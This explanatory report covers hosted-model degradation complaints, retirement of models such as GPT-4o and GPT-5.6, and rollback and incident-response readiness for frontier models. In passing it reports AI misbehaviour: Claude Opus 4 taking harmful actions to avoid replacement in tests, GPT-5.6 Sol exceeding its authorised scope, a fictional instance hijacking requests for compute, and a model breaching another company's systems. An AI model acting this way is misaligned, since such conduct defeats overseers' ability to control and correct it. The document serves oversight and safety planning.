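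Testing random requests would probably have missed the limits. If 0.03% of requests trigger them, 250 typical requests have only about a 7% chance of including one that does. There was also no earlier Fable 5 to compare with. An auditor who already suspected something could have given Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same questions about training systems and about ordinary programming. It would have been suspicious if Fable 5 did much better on the programming questions but no better on the ones about training systems. The public learned of the limits because Anthropic had written them down.

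The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol in July concerned its reasoning setting. A customer who records only the model's name can easily mistake a change of setting for a weaker model. When Willison gave the three GPT-5.6 models the same drawing prompt at six levels of effort, the cost ranged from 0.71 cents for the smallest model with no reasoning to 48.55 cents for Sol at the maximum. OpenAI raised Sol's score on puzzle games by changing two settings, then warned that evaluations "rarely measure models in isolation".

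OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 29, 2026) described significant optimisations at every major layer of its technology, including the software that runs the models. Such changes can affect a model's answers, and a company can make them without renaming the model. But neither the range of settings nor the optimisations show that OpenAI secretly weakened Sol. Customers can investigate by repeating the same prompts at a fixed effort level and counting the tokens they pay for. If the count suddenly halves, the model is probably reasoning less.

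The evidence for the September complaints about GPT-6 Astra is weaker. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article on a Chinese platform for user-uploaded content, reports that praise for the model turned to complaints within days of its release. Some users, particularly Chinese speakers, believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The article suggests a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits as possible causes. It also reports that OpenAI released an app update on September 15, which some users said had partly helped. It quotes no OpenAI statement confirming the rerouting.

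The article also recommends a web page that claims to identify which GPT model is answering. The user gives the model three challenges and pastes in the replies. The page relies on models' tendency to have characteristic habits when asked for random numbers. The principle is sound and resembles model equality testing, but three replies are a very small sample, and an unusual result could also come from a different system prompt or effort level. A stronger test would send the same prompts many times through both the app and the API, with the same settings as far as possible. Even a clear difference wouldn't show which was better, so the auditor would still need to compare them on real tasks.

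Official notices may not settle such questions quickly. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into a "potential issue" and listed three affected parts of the company's API. This first notice did not describe what had got worse, so customers could not tell whether their own work was at risk.

### Are users just noticing more faults?

Another explanation for these complaints is that users get used to a model and start to notice its faults. After an impressive first week, they give it harder tasks and more of them. Someone who goes from 10 tasks a day to 50 will see daily failures rise from 2 to 10, even if the model still succeeds 80% of the time. People also post about failures more readily than about ordinary successes.

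快科技 observes that such complaints follow almost every major release within days. That timing fits both growing familiarity and a shortage of computing power as new users arrive. Familiarity explains the complaints less well when they begin abruptly, affect one product but not another, or stop after a repair. Anthropic's confirmed faults are another reason not to dismiss users, and the Fable 5 limits show that a company may weaken some answers on purpose. Anthropic said those limits were meant to avoid speeding up other AI developers, so the case isn't evidence that companies secretly weaken models to save money.

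A customer can test whether a hosted model has changed or people have just become harder to please by saving prompts and answers from the first week. A month later, the customer runs the same prompts again, mixes the old and new answers, and asks someone to rate them without knowing which are which. If only people's standards have changed, the two sets should get about the same ratings. If the new answers do clearly worse, the service has probably changed.

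### What customers can do

The simplest protection is to pin a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of a general name, which the supplier can point to a newer model. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in that version on OpenAI's API between June and December 2025. Customers also need to keep the effort level, temperature and system prompt constant, because pinning the model does not control them.

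Pinning fails if the supplier changes the serving stack or serves a different model under the same name. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model, as Chauvin and colleagues confirmed from its public change log. A customer who had not read the log would not have known about the switch. Pinning is also temporary, because suppliers eventually retire old versions.

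A private evaluation can catch what pinning misses. The customer collects tasks from its own work, decides how to mark them and saves the first results for comparison. An insurer might use 200 past claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Keeping the tasks private makes it less likely that a developer will train on them, which would raise the score without making the model better at new claims.

The test's main weakness is its small sample. By the formula for canaries, 200 answers are enough to detect a fall from 60% to 50%, but far too few to detect a fall to 57%. Cost also limits how often a customer can run the test. If each task cost as much as Willison's most expensive drawing, running 200 tasks daily would cost $97 a day, or about $35,000 a year. A customer can save most of that by running the full test mainly when a cheap alarm goes off, but should still run it occasionally at other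 times in case the alarm misses something.

The evaluation can also go out of date as the customer's work changes. If another hosted model grades the answers, that model may change too, and if it becomes stricter, the model under test will appear to have declined. Regrading some of the saved answers will reveal this, since their scores should stay the same if the grader hasn't changed.

Neither pinning nor testing helps if the service becomes unavailable. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page from a software vendor, reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after launch, following a US export-control directive. A customer with a second supplier could have moved its work there. A second supplier also helps with diagnosis, because if both models' scores fall on the same day, the likelier cause is the customer's own data or marking.

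This protection fails if the two suppliers depend on the same cloud or resell the same model, since one fault can affect both. It also fails if the customer has tuned its prompts to the first model and never tested them on the second. Amazon's experience with fallbacks suggests sending the second supplier a small share of real work all the time. Even then, the supplier may not have capacity for the rest when other customers need to switch too.

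## Retiring GPT-4o and GPT-5.6: withdrawing models that people still want

A customer who pins a dated version of a model can keep it only until the supplier retires it. A model's weights don't degrade with age, and suppliers retire most large language models because a successor exists, whether or not the old model's answers have got worse. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of current and retired models, gives the reason as making room for new releases. The successor is usually better on average, but it may be worse at the task a customer used the old model for.

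### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it made the new model the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users. The company removed GPT-4o from the app without warning, although developers could still use it through the API, as Willison noted at the time. After protests, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. Sam Altman assured them of ample notice if the company decided to retire it, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

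On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said some subscribers had wanted the model returned the previous August because they preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. It argued that newer models and new tone controls now met those needs, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business customers could keep using it until April 3 in Custom GPTs, assistants they had set up for their own tasks.

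Developers kept access to GPT-4o for longer. In October 2026, OpenAI notified them that the remaining dated versions would shut down on January 14, 2027. These include the August 2024 version. Chauvin and colleagues had monitored that version for half a year and detected no change, so decay is an unlikely reason for withdrawing it.

### GPT-5.6 makes way for GPT-6.2

Around November 23, 2026, OpenAI brought GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's main chat page and announced that it would retire the GPT-5.6 models on December 23. OpenAI had added the new model to its tools for office work and programming less than a week earlier, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026). Levytam (2026) writes in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that OpenAI had tuned the model for conversation and reported gains in understanding images, following instructions and researching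 on the web.

*ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of GPT-5.6 consider GPT-6.2 inferior, and quotes the reaction "this is painful". Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) describes similar protests on X. These complaints are weak evidence that the new model is worse. They appeared within about two days, when users knew the old model well but had barely tried the new one, and users could see which model had written each answer.

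However, OpenAI could hardly argue that few people used GPT-5.6, the model that Plus and Pro subscribers chatted with. OpenAI had retuned it for them on August 6. In *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), it promised more reliable facts, more focused answers and useful corrections when agreeing would not help. Subscribers will lose that version less than five months after they got it.

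Models in ChatGPT now normally last only months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and withdrew it on October 14, according to Дорошенко's *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*, and GPT-5.1 lasted about four months. Users who adapt their prompts and habits to each new model may have to do so two or three times a year.

### Why companies withdraw working models

Companies retire models that people still want mainly because computing capacity is limited. Each model occupies its own group of chips, even when few people use it. Servers are also most efficient when they process many requests together, and a rarely used model receives too few to fill a batch. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. To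 keep enough capacity for old and new applications, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026 to people who had already used them.

How many old models a company keeps available is partly its own choice. A commenter on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* pointed out that OpenAI kept on the order of 100 models in its API. OpenAI later cut that number sharply. In a reply to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer called the 2026 shutdown list unprecedented.

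Old models also need upkeep. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists customer support, evaluation, safety monitoring and a cluttered menu among the drawbacks of each extra model. If a company changes its safeguards 20 times a month and tests every change on every model, it runs 20 tests with one model and 100 with five.

Sometimes the old model has a safety fault. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style. That style is most dangerous for the people most attached to the model, since they are the most likely to rely on its approval. OpenAI's January announcement did not give the style as a reason for retiring the model. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to exceed its authorised scope, which GPT-6 Astra did not do in OpenAI's tests. That is a good reason to move automated work to a newer model, but it matters much less to someone who wants help with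 a poem.

### What people lose

For a business, the withdrawal of a model mostly means extra work. Its prompts, tests and programs fit the old model, and the replacement may not accept the same requests. For example, Anthropic removed the temperature and top-p settings from the October 2026 version of its API, so a program that still sends them gets an error.

Some customers have also *fine-tuned* an OpenAI model, which means training it further on their own examples. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4o will therefore lose it on January 14, 2027. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform on January 6.

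*Embedding models*, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning, cause a similar problem. Lists from different models usually can't be compared, so a company that changes models has to process its whole archive again. The developer who criticised OpenAI's 2026 list wanted a year's notice for these models.

Individual users may lose something closer to a relationship. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that some people tried to recreate the model, and quotes a psychologist on why the attachment is hard to break. Any copy that depends on OpenAI's API will stop working when OpenAI removes GPT-4o from it. Willison relays an argument about the August removal that a chatbot should probably be more careful with questions such as whether to leave a partner, but that someone who already relies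 on it for such advice may suffer if that help suddenly disappears.

Once a supplier retires a version, researchers outside the company can no longer repeat experiments on it. They can't rerun a comparison like the 2023 study of GPT-4's March and June versions, or check whether a surprising result came from the model or from a mistake in the test. Saved answers help only with questions that someone asked while the model was available.

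### The users' case against the 0.1% figure

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% for GPT-4o's remaining users would mean between 500,000 and a million people, based on ChatGPT's weekly users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and, according to OpenAI, a billion by August 2026. The number of people using GPT-4o on any one day was probably lower, because fewer people use ChatGPT each day than each week.

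The percentage also depends on who could choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, who had to select it themselves. If one user in 20 subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

The users' strongest argument is that OpenAI promised ample notice and then gave 15 days. They could also point out that GPT-4o kept running for developers, so the company still had the weights, the software and some servers for it. OpenAI's best reply is that a model for a few developers needs far less capacity than one open to every subscriber. But that is a better reason to limit use or raise the price than to give such short notice.

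### Notice periods in late 2026

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants and possibly as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act sooner. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models and gives each active model an earliest possible retirement date, usually a year after release. Google's *Gemini 弃用* also listed earliest dates in December 2025, but Google's recent retirements have come with much less warning. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the latest announcements.

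| Model | Who loses access | Announced | Takes effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT users | Jan 29, 2026 | Feb 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT users | May 28, 2026 | Aug 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT users | about Nov 23, 2026 | Dec 23, 2026 | about 30 days |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's developers | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 92 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's developers | Nov 23, 2026 | Jan 22, 2027 | 60 days |
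| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's developers | Nov 2, 2026 | Dec 1, 2026 | 29 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google's developers | Dec 1, 2026 | Dec 15, 2026 | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google's developers | Oct 8, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | none |

OpenAI gave six months' notice before retiring GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but only three months for GPT-4o, and its GPT-4o announcement does not cite safety or compliance. Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period but no longer exceeds it by much. It gave 76 to 189 days' notice for retirements announced between January and October 2025, and 60 to 62 days for every dated retirement announced since December 2025.

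Google's commitments were the least dependable. In September 2026 it wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. About six weeks later it announced that it would retire two of them. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google called its most capable model at launch, will have been available for only nine weeks.

These policies cover developers, and none of the three companies' notices sets a minimum period for consumers. Notice in ChatGPT has ranged from none in August 2025 to the 90 days that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record for o3. OpenAI lets larger customers keep using some older models for a limited transition period under its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Some developers can also arrange dedicated servers to run a model after its public shutdown.

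The companies also handle requests to retired models differently. A request to a retired Claude model normally fails, so the developer finds out at once. Google sends requests for its retired models to a successor, which keeps applications running, but the customer may not notice that the answers now come from a different model. Google warns that Argon's replacement, Gemini 4 Carbon, can use more reasoning on hard tasks, which makes answers slower and more expensive. A developer who missed the announcement might spend days looking for a fault in their own software.

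### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models it uses heavily inside the company from then on. Storing a model costs little compared with serving it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

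Anthropic also promised to interview each model before its retirement and keep a report. It had tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers included requests for a standard interview process and for more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and a support page. It does not promise to act on models' answers, and it says its most speculative concern is that retirement might harm the models.

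Anthropic has more evidence for its safety concern. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 took harmful actions to avoid replacement when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that a less threatening retirement process will make such behaviour less likely. The same tendency could interfere with a rollback, which also replaces a running model.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still choose it in the Claude app and that developers can apply for access. The company also set up a newsletter for the model's essays after its interview answers expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for later models, and it has retired seven more since. In December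 2026, the company still described making past models public again as a hope.

### Stored, restartable or running

A company would often want a retired model back if its successor failed. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had found that more of the model's answers were being flagged for their content. OpenAI could do this because the previous version was still available. An old model's usefulness in an emergency depends on which of three states it is in.

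| State | What the company has | What it must do to bring the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | A file | Find chips, make the weights run on current software, restore prompts and safeguards, and test everything |
| Restartable | The file and a complete setup that engineers have recently tested | Load the model onto servers and check it |
| Carrying traffic | Servers that are already answering users | Send more requests to it and add servers |

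Anthropic's commitment guarantees only the model's weights and does not mention the serving stack, although the company's faults in 2025 showed that the same weights can give bad answers on faulty software. After two years of new chips and compilers, engineers might need weeks to get an old model working properly, and they could no longer compare it with a running original. Prompts and answers saved while the model was in service would let them check its output.

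To keep a retired model restartable, engineers have to practice restarting it regularly. Commenters on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* disagreed about how much this would cost. One suggested restarting old models from time to time and expected the computing cost to be negligible. Another thought it would cost nearly as much as running them continuously. The cost probably depends on how much old software the engineers have to maintain.

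A model that is still serving requests is the easiest to return to, even if few people use it. In August 2025, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but not from the API, which probably helped the company restore it. GPT-5.6 may also remain in the API after December 23, because OpenAI's November list of planned API shutdowns does not include it. OpenAI would still need enough spare servers to move ChatGPT's users back.

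Rollback therefore becomes harder if a fault goes unnoticed until the older model is retired. GPT-5.6 and its successor overlap in ChatGPT for about 30 days, but Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the lower effort setting in Claude Code. A similar fault in GPT-6.2 Sol could outlast the overlap.

Customers have even less time, because they need part of the notice period to prepare. If a company with 60 days' notice spends 45 of them testing and moving to the new model, it has 15 days left to switch back. In the earlier canary example, a three-point fall in good answers took 21 days to detect, so this company would detect the same fall about six days after losing access to the old model. Moving a small share of its work in the first week would give it time to detect the fall before then, but would not delay the retirement.

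## Rollback readiness for frontier models

A company that still has a working older model can take too long to restore it. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o after an update made the model too flattering. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) could do far more harm in a day if it helped someone design a pathogen or broke into other organisations' computers.

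O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, argue that developers should prepare before release for a model that turns out to be dangerous, because tests will not catch every danger. A model can also become more dangerous after release, even if its weights stay the same. For example, users may run it as an agent or connect it to tools that the developer did not anticipate during testing. The proposal adapts incident response from cybersecurity and covers only models that the developer can still control, such as those it offers through an API.

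### From a blocked user to a full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses into five classes.

| Class | Examples | What stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block suspected attackers, or serve only an approved list | Normal service for everyone else, or for the list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | The whole model, but less of it |
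| Limits on capability | Filter outputs, stop fine-tuning, restrict how far the model can act alone | The remaining functions |
| Limits on use | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing | Other uses |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut its power, destroy it, or ban its return until independent reviewers approve | Nothing from that model |

Rollback determines what customers get in place of a model that the developer has restricted or shut down, so it is not a separate class here. Developers can also combine measures, as Anthropic did when it sent restricted Fable 5 requests to an older model and kept using Fable 5 for the rest.

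Developers can use narrow measures on weak evidence because blocking one innocent user does little damage, whereas a needless shutdown might disable software in a hospital. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for shutdown. But a narrow measure works only if the developer knows where the danger is coming from. In one of their fictional cases, attackers use one company's leaked model to get past the filters on a rival company's model. The rival considers keeping its approved customers connected but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue the attack.

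### Deciding before the emergency

Preparation starts with a list of threats and the weaknesses that could lead to them. For each threat, the developer sets a trigger, an observation that starts a response. For biological weapons, the trigger might be evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would plan to hold an emergency meeting, then restrict the model to approved safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until engineers have fixed the problem.

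The developer also has to build the tools for each response, write down who may use them, and train those people. After release, analysts investigate each alert to separate real incidents from false alarms and authorised tests. They first contain any real incident, perhaps by disabling an account, and then repair the cause, which can take much longer. Before restoring the model, the developer tests the repair, ideally with outside reviewers, and updates its list of threats.

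Another fictional case illustrates this process. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of a model's answers have nothing to do with the questions, and over the next hour the share rises to 30%. One instance of the model has been replacing other users' requests with its own to get more computing power. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, software automatically cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the requests. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down without asking them.

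The case doesn't define the 3% trigger precisely enough. Only about a tenth of the stray answers reach a person who could mark them, because programs receive the rest. If the limit is 3% of all answers, the first hour's 15% fault can lead people to mark at most about 1.5%. The 30% fault would just reach the limit if people marked every bad answer they saw. If the limit is 3% of the answers people see, the 15% fault would reach it once people marked one in five of the bad answers they saw.

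Some faults cause serious harm before people can meet to decide on a response. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They also describe Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. Giving many people the power to stop a model makes a missed emergency less likely but causes more false alarms. If each of 50 people wrongly stopped a model once in ten years, customers would lose access to it five times a year on average. A developer could let many people pause a single feature but let only the shift leader shut down the whole model.

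### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have committed to

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) compared the commitments with standard cybersecurity practice and found gaps in monitoring after release and in incident response. The companies have since written much longer safety frameworks, but these deal mainly with whether to release a model.

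Anthropic has become less specific about withdrawing models. In version 2.2 of its safety policy, from May 2025, it promised to "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the danger threshold if it could not put the required safeguards or an adequate stopgap in place. This promise was narrow, and Anthropic expected to need it rarely. The company also promised to run exercises for incidents, including severe vulnerabilities in deployed models.

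Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, contains neither promise. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The policy does not name a substitute if neither can be reached. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The policy sets no trigger or deadline for rolling back a deployed model and requires no rollback drills.

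Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy instead committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic explains that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic handles some legal requirements in separate documents, so the policy's omission of a drill does not prove that its engineers never practise.

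OpenAI has published more exact deadlines, but they are for its research. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. This rule covers release and does not specify how quickly the company would withdraw a model that later failed to meet it.

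OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a slow investigation does not keep a dangerous job running. OpenAI set these deadlines after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

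In November, OpenAI described the system that carries out such a pause. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier, and the software that runs the model checks for permission the next time the job requests output. The article attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to a cache of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests that depend on it.

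That last feature suits research, where a false stop wastes time and money. In a public service, the same design would cut off every customer whenever the control system failed. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its customer services are more centralised and that it can already take deployments down in an emergency. The article gives no time limit for a shutdown, and a rollback also requires restoring an earlier version of the model.

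OpenAI's rules are still changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues, and says the company is still working on a framework for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 18, has a section on incident response and disclosure as well as sections on testing and monitoring.

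The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also concentrates on release. When a model reaches a critical capability level, a governance body has to approve a written safety argument before the model becomes generally available. Google DeepMind updates the argument and the safeguards afterwards, but the framework sets no deadline for restoring an older model.

### Seven conditions that an auditor could test

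A promise to be ready is hard to check, whereas an auditor could watch a developer try each of the following.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| A safe earlier version | Run today's safety tests on it, not just the ones from its launch |
| Capacity to serve it | Send it real traffic, then time how quickly engineers can add machines |
| Compatible prompts, tools and agent memory | Replay recent agent tasks on it, including memory that the newer model wrote |
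| Agreed triggers | Apply them to records of past incidents and of ordinary days, and count the misses and false alarms |
| Authority to act at night | Page the shift leader at 3 a.m. without warning and see whether they can start a rollback alone |
| Notice to dependent customers | Send them a test alert and count how many can switch to a fallback |
| Timed drills | Restore the old model for part of the traffic and record the time to detect and the time to restore |

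Agent memory is the newest of these problems. Suppose a programming agent keeps notes between sessions, and a faulty new model writes, "The payment tests are unreliable, so skip them." After a rollback, the old model reads the note and skips the tests too. Engineers could restore the notes from before the update, but users would lose any useful notes the agent had written since. If each note is labeled with the model version that wrote it, engineers can set aside the suspect ones and keep the rest.

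The rollback tools also have to work when other things have failed. Ee and colleagues recall a US bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, so a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. A developer's safeguards can also fail together if they share a login system, a network or even a model. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, so rollback tools could depend on the very model the developer wants to remove. To find this out before an emergency, developers should run at least one drill with the faulty model and the usual control systems switched off.

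A drill on real traffic could cause an outage if an engineer makes a mistake. Starting with 1% of traffic limits the damage and would still reveal a missing file or an expired password. It would not reveal a shortage of machines, so the developer also needs an occasional larger drill.

### How long a full restoration takes

Suppose a developer keeps the old model on 10% of its machines and can convert another 5% each hour. Converting the remaining 90% takes 18 hours. After eight hours, half the machines are running the old model.

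During those 18 hours, some customers still get the faulty model. If traffic is steady and the conversion proceeds at a constant rate, the faulty model's share falls from 90% to zero and averages 45%. It therefore answers as many requests as the whole service receives in 8.1 hours (0.45 × 18). The table compares this plan with three others.

| Machines already running the old model | Converted each hour | Full restoration | Faulty answers, in hours of normal traffic |
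|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 hours | 10.0 |
| 10% | 5% | 18 hours | 8.1 |
| 20% | 5% | 16 hours | 6.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 hours | 4.1 |

Converting machines twice as fast helps more than holding twice as many ready. Even so, holding the first 10% ready is valuable because it shows that the old model still works and lets it take over serving the most important customers immediately.

How much a faster rollback helps depends on how long the fault went unnoticed. OpenAI took about three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery. If 90% of traffic goes to the faulty model, a three-day delay adds about 65 hours' worth of faulty answers, so cutting the rollback from 18 hours to 9 would reduce the total number of faulty answers by only about 6%. If the developer detects the fault in 30 minutes, the same cut reduces the total by almost half.

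When the danger is severe, the developer can switch the new model off everywhere, leaving most customers without service for a while, and reserve the old model's 10% for hospitals and other users who cannot wait. Engineers may then be able to convert many more than 5% of the machines an hour, because the others no longer have customers to serve. The calculation also assumes that both models need the same computing power. If the old model handles only 80% as many requests per machine, a fifth of normal demand will remain unserved even when every machine is running it.

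### Where rollback fails

A developer cannot recall model weights after people download them. It can take down the file and publish a safer version, but existing copies will keep working. Theft causes the same problem, and so might a future model that copied itself to other computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help, because most large-scale AI services run on big clusters of chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer who runs a dangerous model on its servers, but it has no control over a copy on someone's own machine. Business partners who hold the weights are easier to deal with, because a contract can require them to follow the developer's instructions.

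Rollback also does not undo an agent's past actions. If a faulty agent has sent 300 emails, deleted a folder and created a new password for itself, someone still has to correct the emails, recover the folder and cancel the password after the old model is restored. This is possible only if the software recorded what each version of the model did and kept backups that the agent could not delete. Some harm cannot be repaired at all, such as when a user has circulated the design of a pathogen before their account is disabled.

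A rollback may not remove a danger if the older model shares it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If criminals learned to use its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for such attacks, returning to GPT-6 Astra might not stop them. GPT-5.6 Sol is an older alternative, but it was more likely to exceed its authorised scope, and ChatGPT users will soon lose access to it.

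If someone discovers a prompt that defeats the safety training of every recent model, all the available versions are suspect, even if the latest update introduced no fault. In O'Brien and colleagues' night-time case, the company keeps its earlier models offline until it has checked them for the same behaviour. The developer then needs another fallback, such as a much weaker model, ordinary software or human staff.

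### Objections to keeping an old model ready

The most obvious objection is cost. If serving the new model costs $1 million a day, keeping an extra 10% of capacity for the old one costs $100,000 a day, or $6 million over 60 days. The reserved machines can serve paying customers who have not yet moved, so they need not sit idle, and the developer needs the reserve only long enough for slow faults in the new version to appear. But a company already short of chips may have to turn other customers away, and a small developer might not be able to afford the reserve.

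Competition is a more difficult problem. A developer that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less cautious rival, even if the danger turns out to be minor. Anthropic gives a similar reason for making some of its commitments depend on what its competitors do. This argument is weaker against a rollback than against a long pause in development, because a company that restores an earlier model still has something to sell. A developer that can roll back therefore loses less business by being cautious. O'Brien and colleagues also propose borrowing an arrangement from shipping, in which companies pay into a shared fund that covers some of a member's losses. A similar AI fund could compensate a developer that had to withdraw a model, although it would need rules to stop careless members from relying on the others.

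Withdrawing a model could also harm customers who depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance, write the fallbacks into contracts, and contact those customers first in an emergency. A fallback can still fail. For example, an emergency service that planned to return to human operators may have let them go. For some tasks, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be wiser to limit the role of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback.

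Old weights are also a security risk, because every stored version is one more thing to steal. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it would delete a dangerous model's weights if it could not protect them adequately, but six months later it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model. The extra risk is probably small while a company is also running a more capable model, which a thief would rather have. It grows if engineers keep the old model on outdated software that nobody patches. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping only the last one or two versions ready to run and storing earlier ones encrypted and offline, though the earlier ones would then take longer to restore.

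### What the law requires in December 2026

European law gives a regulator the clearest power to remove a frontier model. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall is meant to reach copies already in use. Before requiring any of these steps, the Commission can hold talks with the provider and make any safety measures it offers legally binding. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

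Providers of the most capable models, which the EU AI Act classes as posing a "systemic risk", also have to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Article 20 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's requirements. The Article 20 duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

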